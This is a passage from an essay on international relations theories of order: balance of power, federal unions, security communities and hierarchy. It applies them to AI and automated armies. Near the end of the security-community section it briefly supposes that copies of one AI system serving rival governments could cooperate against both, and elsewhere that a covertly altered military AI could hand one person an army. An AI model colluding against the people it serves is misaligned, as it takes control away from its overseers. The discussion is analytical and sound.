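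Waltz could reply that both empires fell, and that the Qin dynasty lasted only fifteen years. But the Han dynasty reunited China soon afterwards, and the old rival states never recovered their independence for long. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, a post on the blog Duck of Minerva that summarizes a review of four books, Daniel Nexon concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger forms of the theory. He sees a case for a weaker form, in which states may arm and ally against threats without necessarily producing a balance.

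Modern Europe is the best case for the realists, but the historian Ludwig Dehio, cited by Kaufman and colleagues, argued that the European balance survived because new powers, above all Russia and the United States, kept entering from the edges. No new power can enter a worldwide system from outside, although one already inside it can still grow, as China has.

### If AI favours attack or makes trade less valuable

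Jackson and Nei do not discuss AI, so what follows is an inference from their model. It applies to states rather than companies, and it assumes that the leading powers stay close enough in strength for coalitions to matter, which AI may change.

In the three-power example with trade, A does not attack C alone because B would help C. If AI gave attackers an advantage of more than two to one, so that γ fell below 0.5, A could beat both of them. A would then gain by attacking, because it would keep the whole 30 and lose only the 20 from its trade with C. This calculation favours A by assuming that it goes on trading with B. If A lost both markets, it would lose 40 and do better to stay at peace.

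It is unclear whether AI will favour attack, since software that finds security flaws can help an intruder break in or help the owner repair the flaws first. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argues that states cooperate more easily when defence has the advantage and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. AI probably makes the second condition harder to meet, since the same data centre can serve both attack and defence. But the evidence that an advantage for attack causes wars is weak. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* points out that scholars drew the idea mainly from the First World War and then used the same war as their main test of it.

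One variant of the model gives the opposite result. If all the attackers must be allied with one another and attack has the advantage, enough equally strong countries can form a stable network without trade. The danger of attack makes every alliance worth keeping, and a country with allies in several separate groups can hold off any one group. Two or three AI powers among many weaker states would not meet these conditions.

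Trade would lose value if AI let each power make at home what it now buys abroad. If each trading relationship in the example were worth 10 instead of 20, A and B would each gain 5 by conquering C together. At present AI also makes powers depend on foreign suppliers, because the most advanced chips come largely from Taiwan and the machines that print them come from the Netherlands.

AI might also raise the gains from conquest. Jackson and Nei note that a country whose wealth lies in its people's skills is a less attractive target, since a conqueror cannot easily take those skills. A country with more of its wealth in data centres, robots and power stations would be a more attractive target, unless its defenders could destroy them before the conqueror arrived.

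## The view that a union of states can check its own centre

James Madison, who wrote *The Federalist Papers* with Hamilton and John Jay, argued in number 39 that the new American constitution would be a mixture of national and federal. ("Federal" then meant roughly what "confederal" means now.) The House of Representatives would represent people in proportion to their numbers, while every state would have two senators. The central government's laws would bind individuals, as in a single nation, but Congress would have only the powers that the Constitution listed. If such a mixture can last, a confederation can cure the weakness Hamilton described without going on to become a unitary state.

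Madison thought the mixture would also protect people from oppression. In number 10 he argued that a large republic contains so many interests that a majority seldom unites to oppress the rest, and that a faction which takes over one state will struggle to spread to the others. In number 51 he added that the people would divide power first between the states and the centre, and then among the branches of each government.

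Deudney (1995), in *The Philadelphian system*, treats the American union from 1787 to 1861 as a distinct kind of political order, which he names after the city where the Constitution was drafted. The centre had no monopoly of legitimate force, so the union was not a full state, and its members had too little independence for it to be a system of states. Deutsch had classed the union after 1789 as an amalgamated community, but Deudney objects that this category does not distinguish it from a totalitarian state.

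### How the American system worked

Americans often spoke as if the states and the centre shared sovereignty. Deudney prefers to say that the people kept sovereignty and gave separate powers to each government, so neither government owed its authority to the other. The state legislatures chose the senators, and many legislatures claimed the right to tell them how to vote. Deudney thinks the Senate weakened as an assembly of the states mainly because this claim failed and parties formed across state lines.

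Most of the armed men served in state militias. Opponents of the Constitution repeatedly warned that it would lead to a standing army, which they regarded as a tyrant's tool. But the War of Independence had shown that militias alone could not defeat professional soldiers. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding the Creation of the U.S. Armed Forces* (2007), the Americans combined a small regular army for expertise with militias for numbers.

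In Federalist No. 46, Madison calculated that no country could keep more than 1 percent of its people in a standing army. For the United States, that meant at most 25,000 or 30,000 soldiers, who would face nearly half a million militiamen led by state-appointed officers. The actual army stayed far below his limit, with about 16,000 men in 1860 for a population of 31 million.

The militias did sometimes restrain the centre, as in 1812, when the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to send theirs to the war with Britain. But a state that can resist a despotic order can also avoid its share of the common defence. The militias were also weaker than Madison's figures suggest. The Alexander Hamilton Society's *1776* calls the colonial militia more a concept than a real force, and in many states compulsory training had lapsed by the 1840s. By then the small size of the federal army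 probably protected the states more than their own forces did.

North and South watched each other's numbers in the Senate, and for decades Congress tried to keep them balanced by admitting free and slave states in pairs, such as Maine and Missouri in 1820 and 1821. But by 1859, after Minnesota and Oregon had joined in succession as free states, there were 18 free states and 15 slave states. Deudney thinks the South's position then seemed beyond recovery unless the union expanded into the Caribbean. This counts against calling the system stable, because the balance between sections was one of its main supports and needed constant expansion.

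The Constitution also limited what the centre could do with its forces. Only Congress could declare war, and it could not fund the army for more than two years at a time. Under a law of 1792, a president needed a judge to state that the courts could not deal with a rebellion before calling out the militia against it. But the framers did not want a weak centre, and Jóhannesson, in *Securing the State*, treats the creation of emergency powers for internal security as central to their work.

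### Protection from two dangers

Deudney calls this system a negarchy because its checks worked against despotism at home as well as war between the states. Realists worry mainly about attack from outside, but Deudney takes from older republican writers the idea that a government can be as dangerous to its people as a foreign army. John Locke observed that a person is worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than under that of 100,000 separate men.

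In the American system, the state militias were supposed to guard against both dangers. If one state attacked another or a rebellion broke out, the centre could call on the militias of the other states. If the centre tried to rule by force, it would have to use the militias against their own states. But a militia could also refuse to put down a rebellion, as the Massachusetts militia did when indebted farmers rebelled in 1786. Deudney notes that this won support for a stronger union.

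The protection from despotism did not extend to everyone. In 1860 nearly four million people were slaves, and the limits on the centre helped protect the state governments that kept them enslaved. A union can therefore prevent tyranny at the centre while its members still practise it. Deudney himself points to the union's many attacks on Native American peoples, who had no place in its system of checks. The Civil War ended the system after about seventy years and left a much stronger centre.

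### When both sides have reason to keep the bargain

Written limits do little unless both levels of government gain by respecting them. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, a draft of an article published in 2005, describe two opposing dangers: the centre may be too weak to stop members from leaving the common costs to others, or strong enough to take over the members.

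In the model, each member can pay into a common fund every year. Suppose the payment is 100, and each 100 that the centre spends on common goods such as defence brings benefits worth 150. Every member values a gain next year at 80% of the same gain now. If all the members could see who had paid, they would not need a centre, because with these numbers the threat to stop paying would keep every member paying in a group of any size. A centre helps when members can hide missed payments, or when it can provide defence more cheaply than they can.

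A member will pay only if the fine for not paying, multiplied by the chance of being caught, is larger than the payment. If the payment is 100 and the centre catches one offender in four, the fine must be more than 400. But a centre with the power to impose such fines may also keep the money. It will spend honestly only if what it can keep every year is worth at least as much to it as taking everything once and losing the members. If it spends 80 of each 100, the 20 it keeps each year is worth 100 today, the same as it could seize, so the members cannot make it spend more than 80. They need it to spend at least 67 to get back what they paid.

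Any division between 67 and 80 can therefore last. If each 100 of common spending brought benefits of only 120, the members would need at least 83, which is above the upper limit of 80, so no bargain would last.

The model does not determine where in this range the members and the centre will settle. De Figueiredo and Weingast see this as a reason for having a constitution. If the members agree beforehand on what counts as an abuse, the centre knows how far it can go, and the members can all respond to the same act and so hold the centre to 80.

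The bargain changes if a member would lose something by leaving. The table uses the earlier numbers, on the assumption that the centre gains whatever a departing member loses, for instance because the member pays the centre to avoid war.

| Cost of leaving | Least spending for which a member stays | Most spending the members can enforce | Value of that to a member who pays 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
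| 0 | 67 | 80 | 120 |
| 50 | 60 | 72 | 108 |
| 100 | 53 | 64 | 96 |

In the last row, a member gets back less than it contributes. It would not have joined if it had known this, but once inside it will stay. This is a real danger because the powers that make a centre useful, such as command of a large army, also make leaving harder. Members who design a union themselves should stop adding to its power when the extra benefit no longer makes up for their loss of bargaining strength. A centre that designs the union will choose more power than this, up to the point where the member that would lose most by leaving would refuse to take part. It can also give worse terms to members that would find leaving hardest.

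In the model, what each member loses by leaving is fixed, but in practice it depends on who else leaves. In 1832 South Carolina declared federal tariffs void within its borders, a crisis de Figueiredo and Weingast use as one of their cases. No other state joined it. Congress authorized President Jackson to use force and also lowered the tariff, and South Carolina gave way. If a member loses 100 by leaving alone but nothing by leaving with the others, members who act together can make the centre spend 80 instead of 64, so the centre has good reason to deal with them one at a time.

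### Did geography do the work?

The early United States had unusual advantages. Oceans and the British navy kept it safer than any European country, and new land in the west eased pressures that might have led to war at home. Deudney accepts that the system depended partly on its time and place, and he links the later growth of presidential power to closer competition with the rest of the world.

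Geography can't be the whole explanation, though. The republics of South America also had oceans beside them, but between 1864 and 1870 Paraguay fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay in one of the deadliest wars in the continent's history. Hamilton had argued in number 8 of *The Federalist Papers* that the Atlantic would spare Americans a large army only while they stayed united, because separate states would soon need armies against each other. The oceans and the union probably protected the country together, and a union with a hostile power on its land border would find it much harder to keep its central army small.

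A union of the whole world would have no such neighbour. Deudney, in *Bounding Power*, argues that the area in which people need to escape both anarchy and hierarchy grows as weapons improve, and that nuclear weapons have extended it to the whole planet. He wants a world government built from mutual restraints. A world state could become a tyranny from which nobody could flee, but without foreign enemies it would not need the military apparatus that makes ordinary states so powerful.

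### Craig's objection

Craig replies that only the United States could lead such a union, and that Russia and China would reject it for the same reason Stalin rejected the Baruch Plan. A union without them would still have armed rivals, so it would need a strong central army after all. The United States could wait for those countries to become liberal, which might never happen. It could also seek enough nuclear superiority to force them to join, but that would create the hierarchy Deudney wants to avoid.

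Much of this objection concerns who would lead the union. Craig takes the demand for American leadership largely from a paper by Deudney and John Ikenberry, but a system of checks among the United States, Russia and China would not logically require it. Craig's own proposal also depends on compromise among these powers, and they would have to give up more to form his world state. It is unclear how they could reach either arrangement. Inoguchi (2008), in a review of *Bounding Power*, complains that Deudney does not explain how the world could reach his arrangement without too much violence or too rigid a hierarchy.

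Hidden weapons are a more serious difficulty for Deudney. A thousand extra muskets in Georgia would hardly have endangered the union of 1789, but a few concealed missiles could decide a conflict between countries that had disarmed. A body that had to find every missile would need the right to search anywhere and the strength to punish a great power, and Craig doubts that it could avoid becoming hierarchical. In a later paper that Craig quotes, Deudney describes an arms control regime on which even the strongest states would depend for their security, but this is more an aim than a way of achieving it. States could keep small nuclear forces of their own so that a little cheating would matter less, but some danger of nuclear war would remain. Deudney's design may reduce that danger, but Craig has the better argument on the narrower question of whether it could end it.

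### What automated forces would change

Madison's calculation depended on armies being made up of people. With human soldiers, a government could arm only a small share of its population, and those soldiers might refuse to fire on their neighbours. Automated forces would remove both limits. Their size would depend on factories, chips and electricity, and a few people who controlled the software could direct them without anyone else's consent. Hamilton assured his critics that the states and popular uprisings could restrain a federal army. *Federalist 29*, a modern essay, points out that the critics expected central power to keep growing, and that later technology sped up that growth.

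A union with automated armies could still have other parts of the American design, such as independent courts, equal votes in a senate and two-year military budgets, because these do not directly require widespread arms. But they restrain a government only if it loses something by ignoring them. In the example above, the members' power came from their ability to stop paying. If the centre could break the bargain, seize the members' data centres and factories, and still extract 30 a year from each member, the members would have less power over it. Even if they could leave without loss, the most they could make it spend would fall from 80 to 56. That spending would be worth only 84 to a member who pays 100, so the member would have done better not to join.

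The closest substitute for the militias would be automated forces that belonged to the members and were together stronger than the centre's. These might be easier to disable than the militias, because a surprise attack might destroy a few large data centres, whereas nobody could have seized half a million muskets from farmhouses in a day. Members would have to spread out their computing power and be able to keep fighting after losing some of it.

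They could also share control of the central forces, for example through software that requires seven of ten members to approve an operation before any machine can act. This would help only if nobody could bypass the requirement. It would also let four members block a defence that the other six needed, so the members would face a new form of the trade-off that de Figueiredo and Weingast describe.

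Anyone planning a coup with human troops has to win over many people who decide separately. Developers might train military AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers sometimes do, but copies of one system would probably all obey or all refuse. A person who secretly altered the original could therefore gain control of the whole army at once. Member states could make this harder if each trained the AI systems for its own part of the common force.

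## The view that states can rule out war among themselves without merging

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed that free states form a league to end all wars among them. Members would keep their own governments, and the league would have no power to coerce them. Hamilton had dismissed such leagues eight years earlier, arguing that a law without a penalty is only advice. Kant saw this weakness but thought that nobody had the right to force a state into anything stronger. He argued that people who live without laws may compel their neighbours to set up a government with them, since nobody is safe until they do. Outsiders may not compel a state in this way, because it already gives its people a legal order.

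Kant also thought that a state made up of nations was a contradiction. A state has a ruler who makes laws and a people who obey them, so many nations under one ruler would become a single nation. Yet a few paragraphs later he writes that the only reasonable way for states to escape lawlessness is to accept the constraints of public law, as individuals do, and form a state of nations that grows until it includes everyone. He calls this world republic the "positive idea". Because states do not want it, he settles for the league as a "negative surrogate", which can hold back war but is always in danger of failing.

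These passages are hard to reconcile, and Kant's interpreters still argue about them. His fear of what a world government might become is probably part of the explanation. In a supplement to the essay, he warns that a world monarchy would turn into despotism and then collapse into anarchy, because laws lose force as a government's territory grows. He considered the league second best but hoped it would last and spread.

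Kant relied on the members' own constitutions, rather than coercion, to keep the peace. He wanted every state to be a republic, by which he meant a representative government whose executive is separate from its legislature. He argued that citizens who must consent to a war will hesitate, because they will have to fight in it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt, whereas a monarch can start one without giving up banquets or hunts. One powerful republic could then serve as a centre for other states to join. Kant also wanted to forbid assassination and incitement to treason in wartime, because enemies who have lost all trust in each other cannot make peace.

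### Karl Deutsch's comparison of past unions

In *Political Community and the North Atlantic Area* (1957), Karl Deutsch and seven colleagues looked for historical evidence on how people might abolish war. The National Academy of Sciences' *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch* (2024) traces the book to an interdisciplinary group at Princeton in 1953 and 1954. Deutsch and his colleagues studied cases including the American union from 1789 to 1877, the unifications of Germany, Italy and Switzerland, England's unions with Wales, Scotland and Ireland, the Habsburg monarchy, and Norway and Sweden.

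As Harvey explains in *Amalgamated Security Communities* (2011), the team distinguished amalgamation, or formal merger, from integration, and a union could have either without the other. Integration meant a sense of community, and institutions strong enough that people could depend on peaceful change for a long time.

| | Integrated | Not integrated |
|---|---|---|
| Common government | The United States in the 1950s | The Habsburg Empire |
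| Separate governments | Norway and Sweden in the 1950s | The United States and the Soviet Union in the 1950s |

The team listed about a dozen conditions for an amalgamated security community. The peoples needed compatible values, a distinctive way of life, and hopes of economic and other gains from the union. Their economies had to grow unusually fast, and their governments had to become more capable. People had to be able to move between regions, communicate through many channels and enter the political elite. Groups also had to change roles fairly often, so that no region was always in the minority.

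A pluralistic security community seemed to require only that its members have compatible political values, that their governments respond to each other's needs quickly and without violence, and that each member be able to predict what the others would do. The team judged such communities "somewhat easier to attain and easier to preserve" than amalgamated ones, as quoted in an essay published by E-International Relations.

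These findings contradict the assumption that the more states merge, the more peaceful their relations become. A common government gives its members more to quarrel over, including who controls it and whether any of them may leave. The American states fought each other from 1861 to 1865 despite sharing a government, while the United States and its northern neighbour, which are governed separately, have not fought since 1815.

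The comparison may make pluralistic communities look more durable than they are, though. Historians can easily see when a merged state breaks up, because it had a founding date and a constitution. But if two separate states slowly lose trust in each other, a scholar may conclude that they never formed a community. Evidence for the conditions is also uneven. When the political scientist Michael Haas compared regional organizations in Asia and the Pacific, he found that compatible values were the main condition with a statistically significant link to success.

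Harvey found that voluntary mergers are unstable when several governments control military forces or the means of producing them. If that is right, a partial merger may be more dangerous than a full merger or none. The finding also counts against Deudney's hope that state militias can make a union safer, since the American states had their own militias when the Civil War began.

### From first contacts to trust

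Deutsch believed that communities grow out of communication, and that trade, migration, tourism and student exchanges would gradually give people on both sides of a border a "we-feeling". To measure this, his team compared contacts across the border with contacts inside each country. Suppose that letters between two countries double from 10 million to 20 million a year, while letters within them triple from 100 million to 300 million. The international share falls from about 9% to 6%, so on this measure the two societies are becoming less integrated.

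Adler and Barnett, in *Security Communities* (1998), object that such counts do not show what the contacts mean to people, since contact can also make enemies. They also mention that Deutsch concluded in 1966 that European integration had effectively stopped by 1958, the year the European Economic Community began work.

In their own account, states start to coordinate for ordinary reasons, such as a common enemy or gains from trade. They do not yet trust one another, so they set up organizations to check that everyone keeps the agreements. Strong states often lead, either because they offer protection and other benefits or because their success makes others want to join.

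Contacts then multiply, and officials learn how their counterparts think. Armies begin to share intelligence and to buy weapons on the assumption that they will fight together. Monitoring matters less, and governments may dismantle some of the bodies that did it. Eventually people in these countries come to see themselves as one group, and their governments stop preparing for war with each other.

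In this account, trust means believing in someone despite uncertainty. Some trust has to exist before a shared identity can form, and then each strengthens the other. Adler and Barnett point out that when France left NATO's joint command and insisted on keeping its own nuclear weapons, its allies did not fear a French attack. Those allies did worry a great deal about weapons that Iraq or Iran might build.

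Their evidence that war has become unthinkable includes unfortified borders and war plans that don't count fellow members as possible opponents, even in the worst case. They also look for a shared view of who the enemies are, decisions by consent, and officials who justify policy by the community's standards. They follow Deutsch in requiring no minimum period of peace. He held that a community exists as soon as neither side fears war or prepares for it, although a longer peace may strengthen it.

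The signs can conflict. In 1930, when the border between the United States and Canada had been largely undefended for decades, the American army and navy approved a plan for war with the British Empire that included an invasion of Canada. Adler and Barnett are also inconsistent about what would count against their theory. They call war between members compelling evidence that a community has ended, but in a note they allow that two members might fight without ending it, just as a murder does not end a village. That exception would make the theory very hard to refute.

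Adler and Barnett suggest that pluralistic communities may be fairly permanent, not halfway stages to a merger. This is clearest for what they call loosely coupled communities, whose members simply expect peace and restrain themselves. Members of a tightly coupled community also share some authority, let people move freely and often combine their forces. The right to use force passes from each state to the group. Such a community has already moved some way towards a common authority, so it fits Wendt's theory nearly as well as theirs. Unlike Wendt, though, they say that a community that depends heavily on enforcement is probably not a security community.

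### Norway and Sweden

Deutsch's best-known pluralistic community is the one Norway and Sweden formed after 1905. Sweden had forced Norway into a union by invading it in 1814, though Norway kept its own constitution and parliament. In June 1905 the Norwegian parliament declared the union dissolved. The immediate dispute was over whether Norway could have its own consuls abroad, which arose only because the two countries shared a foreign service.

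Norway and Sweden both mobilized troops in 1905 but negotiated a settlement over their separation. *1905 and All That*, which asks whether the separation offers a model for Quebec and Canada, questions how peaceful it was. Berg (2009), in *The Nineteenth Century Norwegian-Swedish Border*, stresses the importance of the Klarälven, a river that rises in Norway and supplied Swedish farms, loggers and power stations. Sweden wanted a guarantee that Norway would not interfere with the water, and Norway agreed because its negotiators doubted that Sweden would otherwise accept a peaceful separation.

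The separation did not immediately create dependable expectations of peace. The countries exchanged military threats over a lobster ground near the entrance to the Oslo fjord before sending the dispute to international arbitration in 1909. Berg also thinks Deutsch dated the peace wrongly. The king's governor closed or demolished Norway's border fortresses in the decade after 1814, so the border was already largely disarmed by the early 1820s. In 1904, a year before the break, the two general staffs secretly agreed to defend a northern railway together if Russia attacked.

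The case therefore only partly supports Deutsch. The two countries kept the peace without a common government, and separation removed some of their reasons to quarrel. But according to Berg, the union had already disarmed the border, so a partial merger may have helped make the later peace possible. Even under the union, the Swedish army entered Norway in 1821 to force concessions from its parliament.

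### Rival explanations for the peace

Western Europe after 1945 had American protection, nuclear weapons nearby, democratic governments and a common enemy, so it is hard to tell which of these kept the peace. Norway and Sweden had neither American protection nor nuclear weapons between 1905 and 1940, and they did not fight, so neither factor is necessary for such a peace, at least between small neighbours. Great powers may be different, because they have more to gain from dominating each other and fewer outside threats to unite them.

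Democracy is harder to rule out as an explanation. The political scientist Bruce Russett argues that democracies do not expect to fight one another or make serious preparations to do so, which would explain the peace without a slow growth of trust. Norway and Sweden were both becoming more democratic after 1905. In *A Realist Stable Peace*, Ericson (2000) explains their relations up to 1940 by a combination of power, threat and a shared democratic identity. Adler and Barnett think liberal ideas may help, but they also see possible communities among the less democratic states of Southeast Asia, where governments share a commitment to economic development. They note, too, that South American states had seldom fought one another for a century. Contact and democracy probably support each other, since open societies find it easier to trade, travel and learn about their neighbours' intentions.

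Realists doubt that any such expectation is secure. Adler and Barnett quote Stephen Walt, who calls shared identity "a weak reed" because loyalties can change quickly and family quarrels are often the most bitter. Adler and Barnett themselves accept that the processes that build a community can also destroy it. Prussia and Austria had lived at peace within the German Confederation since 1815, but they fought in 1866 over which would lead Germany. In January 2025, Donald Trump declined to rule out military force to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, an American ally since 1949. Such a remark can weaken an expectation that took decades to form.

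### When power grows faster than trust

Neither Deutsch's team nor Adler and Barnett wrote about AI, so applying their work to it is inference. The main difficulty is that peace takes years to become good evidence of a neighbour's intentions. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that its neighbour is an opportunist, who would attack in any given year with a probability of 10%. After two years without an attack, the chance that the neighbour is an opportunist is still about 45%, and after 20 years it is about 11%. If an opportunist would wait until AI had given it a decisive lead, the peaceful years before that would be no evidence of its intentions.

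Adler and Barnett could answer that contact changes what states want as well as revealing it. The United States overtook Britain economically in the late nineteenth century, and the two became close allies instead of fighting over the change. But that took decades, and a lead in AI might grow in months. States in existing security communities, such as Norway and Sweden, would enter a period of rapid change already trusting each other. The United States and China would still have to build that trust, and might have too little time.

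AI could also weaken Kant's reason for expecting republics to be peaceful, which is that citizens hesitate to start wars they will have to fight and pay for. If machines did the fighting and an automated economy covered the cost, voters would have less to lose from a war, and friendly feelings between two peoples might have less influence on the few who controlled the machines. Better translation, however, would favor peace by making it easier for ordinary people in rival countries to talk.

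AI systems could communicate with each other extremely fast, but this would not necessarily build trust between them. Developers usually fix a system's internal numbers after training, so it can exchange millions of messages with another system, and even keep notes on them, without any lasting change in its aims. Its developers could train it further on records of past cooperation, but they would then be choosing its attitude to its partners. They may also replace it within a year with a version that might behave differently.

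Copies of a single AI system would meet some of Deutsch's conditions from the start, because they could predict each other well. If two rival governments both relied on such copies, the copies might find it easier to settle disputes, but also to cooperate against both governments.

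## The view that order comes from strong protectors and dependent allies

Deutsch and his successors explained the peace in Western Europe and North America by the slow growth of trust. Lake thinks a strong protector mattered more, at least at the start. On his account, the United States defended these countries, contained their quarrels and disciplined any that threatened their neighbours. He points out that Central America and the Caribbean belong to a peaceful North American order although their peoples have no common identity with Americans.

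### A bargain over protection and policy

Lake argues that one state can have authority over another even under anarchy. By authority he means a right to command that the other side accepts as binding. A governor gets this right from a constitution, but a dominant state must earn it by supplying order, which includes safety from attack, secure property and some confidence that others will keep their agreements. In return, the citizens of the subordinate state accept some of the dominant state's commands as legitimate.

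A protector's commands usually cover only some matters. A country may accept that it must not ally with its protector's rivals, yet refuse to send troops to its protector's wars. The more matters the protector can decide, the more hierarchical the relationship.

Both sides take a risk. The subordinate neglects its own army and its ties with other states, so it has little to fall back on if the protector stays away or asks for more. The protector risks being drawn into its clients' quarrels. Lake expects the bargain to last only while both sides keep to it. A protector that never helped would lose its authority, so it has to help fairly often, but it avoids unconditional promises so that its clients stay cautious. Clients show their acceptance of its authority by following it into wars that hardly concern them, as most Latin American states did in the Second World War. Lake notes that in the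 1991 Gulf War the Gulf states gave up their independent foreign policies and followed the United States, which in turn built a broad coalition that restricted its own freedom of action.

A protector has reasons to take on a whole region. Once it has paid for ships, aircraft and bases to defend one country, defending the neighbours costs much less. Neighbours outside the arrangement gain from the calm without giving anything up, so the protector has reason to bring them in, and it can press them to join by taking its client's side in disputes. After 1945 the United States applied this kind of pressure through the prospect of rearming Germany, and so extended its authority over the rest of Western Europe. Having several clients also makes enforcement look more legitimate. When American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965, the Organization of American States turned the operation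 into a multilateral mission, although the Latin American contingent never reached 14% of the size of the American one.

### What the figures show about dependent allies

Lake measures American security hierarchy from 1950 to 2000 with two indicators. The first is the number of American troops in a country relative to its population. The second is how few allies the country has that are not also allies of the United States. An American ally with no such outside allies gets the top score on this indicator, and one with three gets about a quarter of it. Lake adds the two indicators and scales the total so that Panama's 1995 score, the highest that year, equals 1. The index misses some dependants, because Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel have no formal alliance with Washington and so score zero on the second indicator.

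Lake (2007), in *Escape from the State of Nature*, found that states in hierarchical relationships spend significantly less of their national income on defence. The course notes *Rules and Enforcement* reach a similar result from the same data with a different statistical model. In that model, a country that scores 0.1 higher on the index spends about 14% less on defence, for example about 2.6% of its income instead of 3%. The notes also test whether dependants start fewer military disputes, which include threats and shows of force. The predicted chance that a country starts one in a given year falls from as much as 8% at the bottom of the index to about 3% at Panama's 1995 level. It drops below 1% at two or three times that level, but few countries ever scored so high. Economic dependence, which Lake measures by trade and currency ties to the United States, has no clear effect on defence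 spending or on starting disputes.

NATO does not fit the pattern. In *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2017) report from their earlier work that most host countries spend less on defence when more American troops arrive, but NATO members spend more. They also found that countries spend more when their neighbours host American troops, the opposite of what they had expected from Lake's theory. American pressure may explain part of NATO's difference. The alliance's treaty obliges members to help themselves as well as one another, and members had to justify any shortfall in an annual review.

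Lake also compares eight regions around the year 2000. North America and Western Europe had high levels of American hierarchy and the most peaceful relations. South Asia, the Middle East and southern Africa had little American hierarchy, and their states still feared war with one another. Southeast Asia is the exception, because its regional organization, ASEAN, developed into a security body after the Americans left Vietnam.

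Eight regions are too few to show that protection causes peace. American hierarchy is concentrated in a few regions, which also differ in many other ways. When Lake controls for region, the measured effects of hierarchy mostly lose statistical significance. He takes this as a sign that the effects of hierarchy and region are hard to separate. A sceptic could just as well conclude that something else about Western Europe, such as democracy, kept the peace there.

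### Can a leading state bind itself?

Realists expect weaker states to combine against a dominant one, but Western Europe and Japan did not combine against the United States. Deudney and Ikenberry (1999), in *The nature and sources of liberal international order*, explain this partly by "co-binding", in which states lock one another into institutions that restrain them all. NATO members promised to defend one another, and they also had joint planning and a joint command. The alliance restrained West Germany, which reassured the French, and committed the United States to Europe.

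The other part of Deudney and Ikenberry's explanation is allies' access to American decision-making. Congress, the president, the departments and the courts share power, and much of the debate is public, so allies can see decisions coming and lobby against them. Japanese companies did so with considerable success on trade policy. Deudney and Ikenberry think this openness, which some realists regard as a weakness, made American leadership tolerable and so reduced the need for coercion.

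They also propose a test. Germany and Japan had accepted limits on their forces and given up nuclear weapons, and it would count against the theory if the two went back to behaving like ordinary great powers after the Cold War. Both have since raised their military spending a good deal, but neither has built nuclear weapons or left its alliance with the United States, so the theory has passed the test so far.

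The weakness of self-binding is that the leading state can usually undo it. Any NATO member may leave after a year's notice. In 2023 Congress barred the president from withdrawing without its consent or that of two thirds of the Senate. That is a real restraint, but no law can make a president willing to defend Estonia. Allies with access to Washington can argue with an unwilling president but cannot compel one.

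Babones, in *Sovereignty in the Millennial World-System*, sees much less reciprocity. He argues that since 1991 the United States has had nearly worldwide authority over other countries' internal affairs. Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand have some say in how it is used. Other main allies run most of their domestic affairs but leave nearly all foreign policy to Washington, though in principle they could take back control. If Babones were right, a hierarchical alliance would already be most of the way to becoming a single world authority. But France and Germany openly opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and Russia and China have nuclear forces that the United States cannot remove.

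### How much a leader asks, and of whom

Protection often benefits countries that do nothing to provide it. In *Choosing How to Cooperate*, Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) model a leading state facing this problem. The leader chooses which states should contribute to a common good and demands the same effort from each. A large state produces more of the good with that effort than a small one. If any member fails to contribute, all members stop contributing for several rounds and then resume.

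Small states have the most reason to cheat, because their own contribution hardly changes how much of the good they enjoy, while the effort is as much of a burden to them as to anyone. The more the leader demands, the larger a state has to be for membership to be worthwhile. In one example with five possible members, the leader does best without the smallest, which has 1% of their combined size. The leader can then ask 8% more of the others, and the total supply of the good rises by almost 6%.

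Stone and colleagues simulated thousands of such worlds. The smaller leader in the table is about a third the size of all the other states combined, and the larger one is half their combined size.

| Other states | Leader | Effort demanded | Share of the others, by size, that join |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many, mostly small | Smaller | 1.80 | 44% |
| Many, mostly small | Larger | 2.86 | 32% |
| Fewer, more of them large | Smaller | 5.04 | 62% |
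| Fewer, more of them large | Larger | 7.40 | 54% |

A more powerful leader therefore forms a narrower coalition and asks more of its members. This assumes that every member makes the same effort. If the leader could set a separate quota for each state, it could get all of them to join.

The outcome also changes if the leader can exclude states that do not contribute. Every state then joins, because outsiders get nothing, and the leader can set contributions at the level it prefers. Larger leaders gain more from this arrangement and choose it unless the drawbacks of exclusion outweigh the gains, as they did in the Cold War. Stone and colleagues remark that the United States could not credibly threaten to abandon Monaco to the Soviet Union for failing to contribute its share.

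### How Athens turned allies into subjects

The best-known case of a protector that became a ruler began as a voluntary alliance. In 478 BC, after the Greeks drove back a Persian invasion, the cities of the Aegean asked Athens to lead them in continuing the war. They met on the island of Delos, where each city had a vote and they kept their treasury. To show that the alliance was permanent, they sank lumps of iron in the sea and swore to stay loyal until the iron floated.

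Some cities supplied warships with crews, and others paid money. According to the historian Thucydides, many of those with ships soon tired of long campaigns and arranged to pay instead. Athens spent the money on its own fleet. Suppose Athens started with 100 ships and the allies had 100 between them. If the allies gave up 50 and Athens used their payments to build 50 more, the alliance would still have 200 ships, but Athens would have 150 of them. Paying saved each city trouble, and its own few ships would have made little difference to the balance, but together the payments funded the fleet that Athens later used to control the cities by force.

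Naxos tried to leave the alliance around 470 BC. Athens besieged it and forced it to rejoin, the first time Athens had done this to an ally. Thasos revolted in 465 BC after a quarrel with Athens over a mine and some trading posts. When it surrendered in the third year of a siege, it had to pull down its walls, hand over its ships and give up the mine. In 454 BC the treasury moved to Athens. By 431 BC only Chios and the cities of Lesbos still supplied ships. Soon afterwards Pericles, the leading Athenian politician, told his fellow citizens that their empire was like a tyranny, which it might have been wrong to take but was dangerous to let go.

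Mytilene, the largest city on Lesbos, revolted in 428 BC. Its envoys told the Spartans that Athens had left the strongest allies free until last and had used their ships and votes against the weaker ones. The allies could not unite in time, since each had an equal vote and its own worries. Athens crushed that revolt too. Many more cities broke away after the Athenians lost a large army and fleet in Sicily in 413 BC, and the alliance ended when Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BC.

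When Athens founded a second league in 378 BC, it tried to bind itself by publicly promising not to collect tribute, station garrisons or own land in allied territory. It kept some of these promises better than others, and within a generation it was asking for contributions and placing garrisons again. Several of the strongest allies left in 357 BC, and this time Athens failed to force them back. Its own weakness probably restrained Athens more than its promises did.

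### The Warsaw Pact

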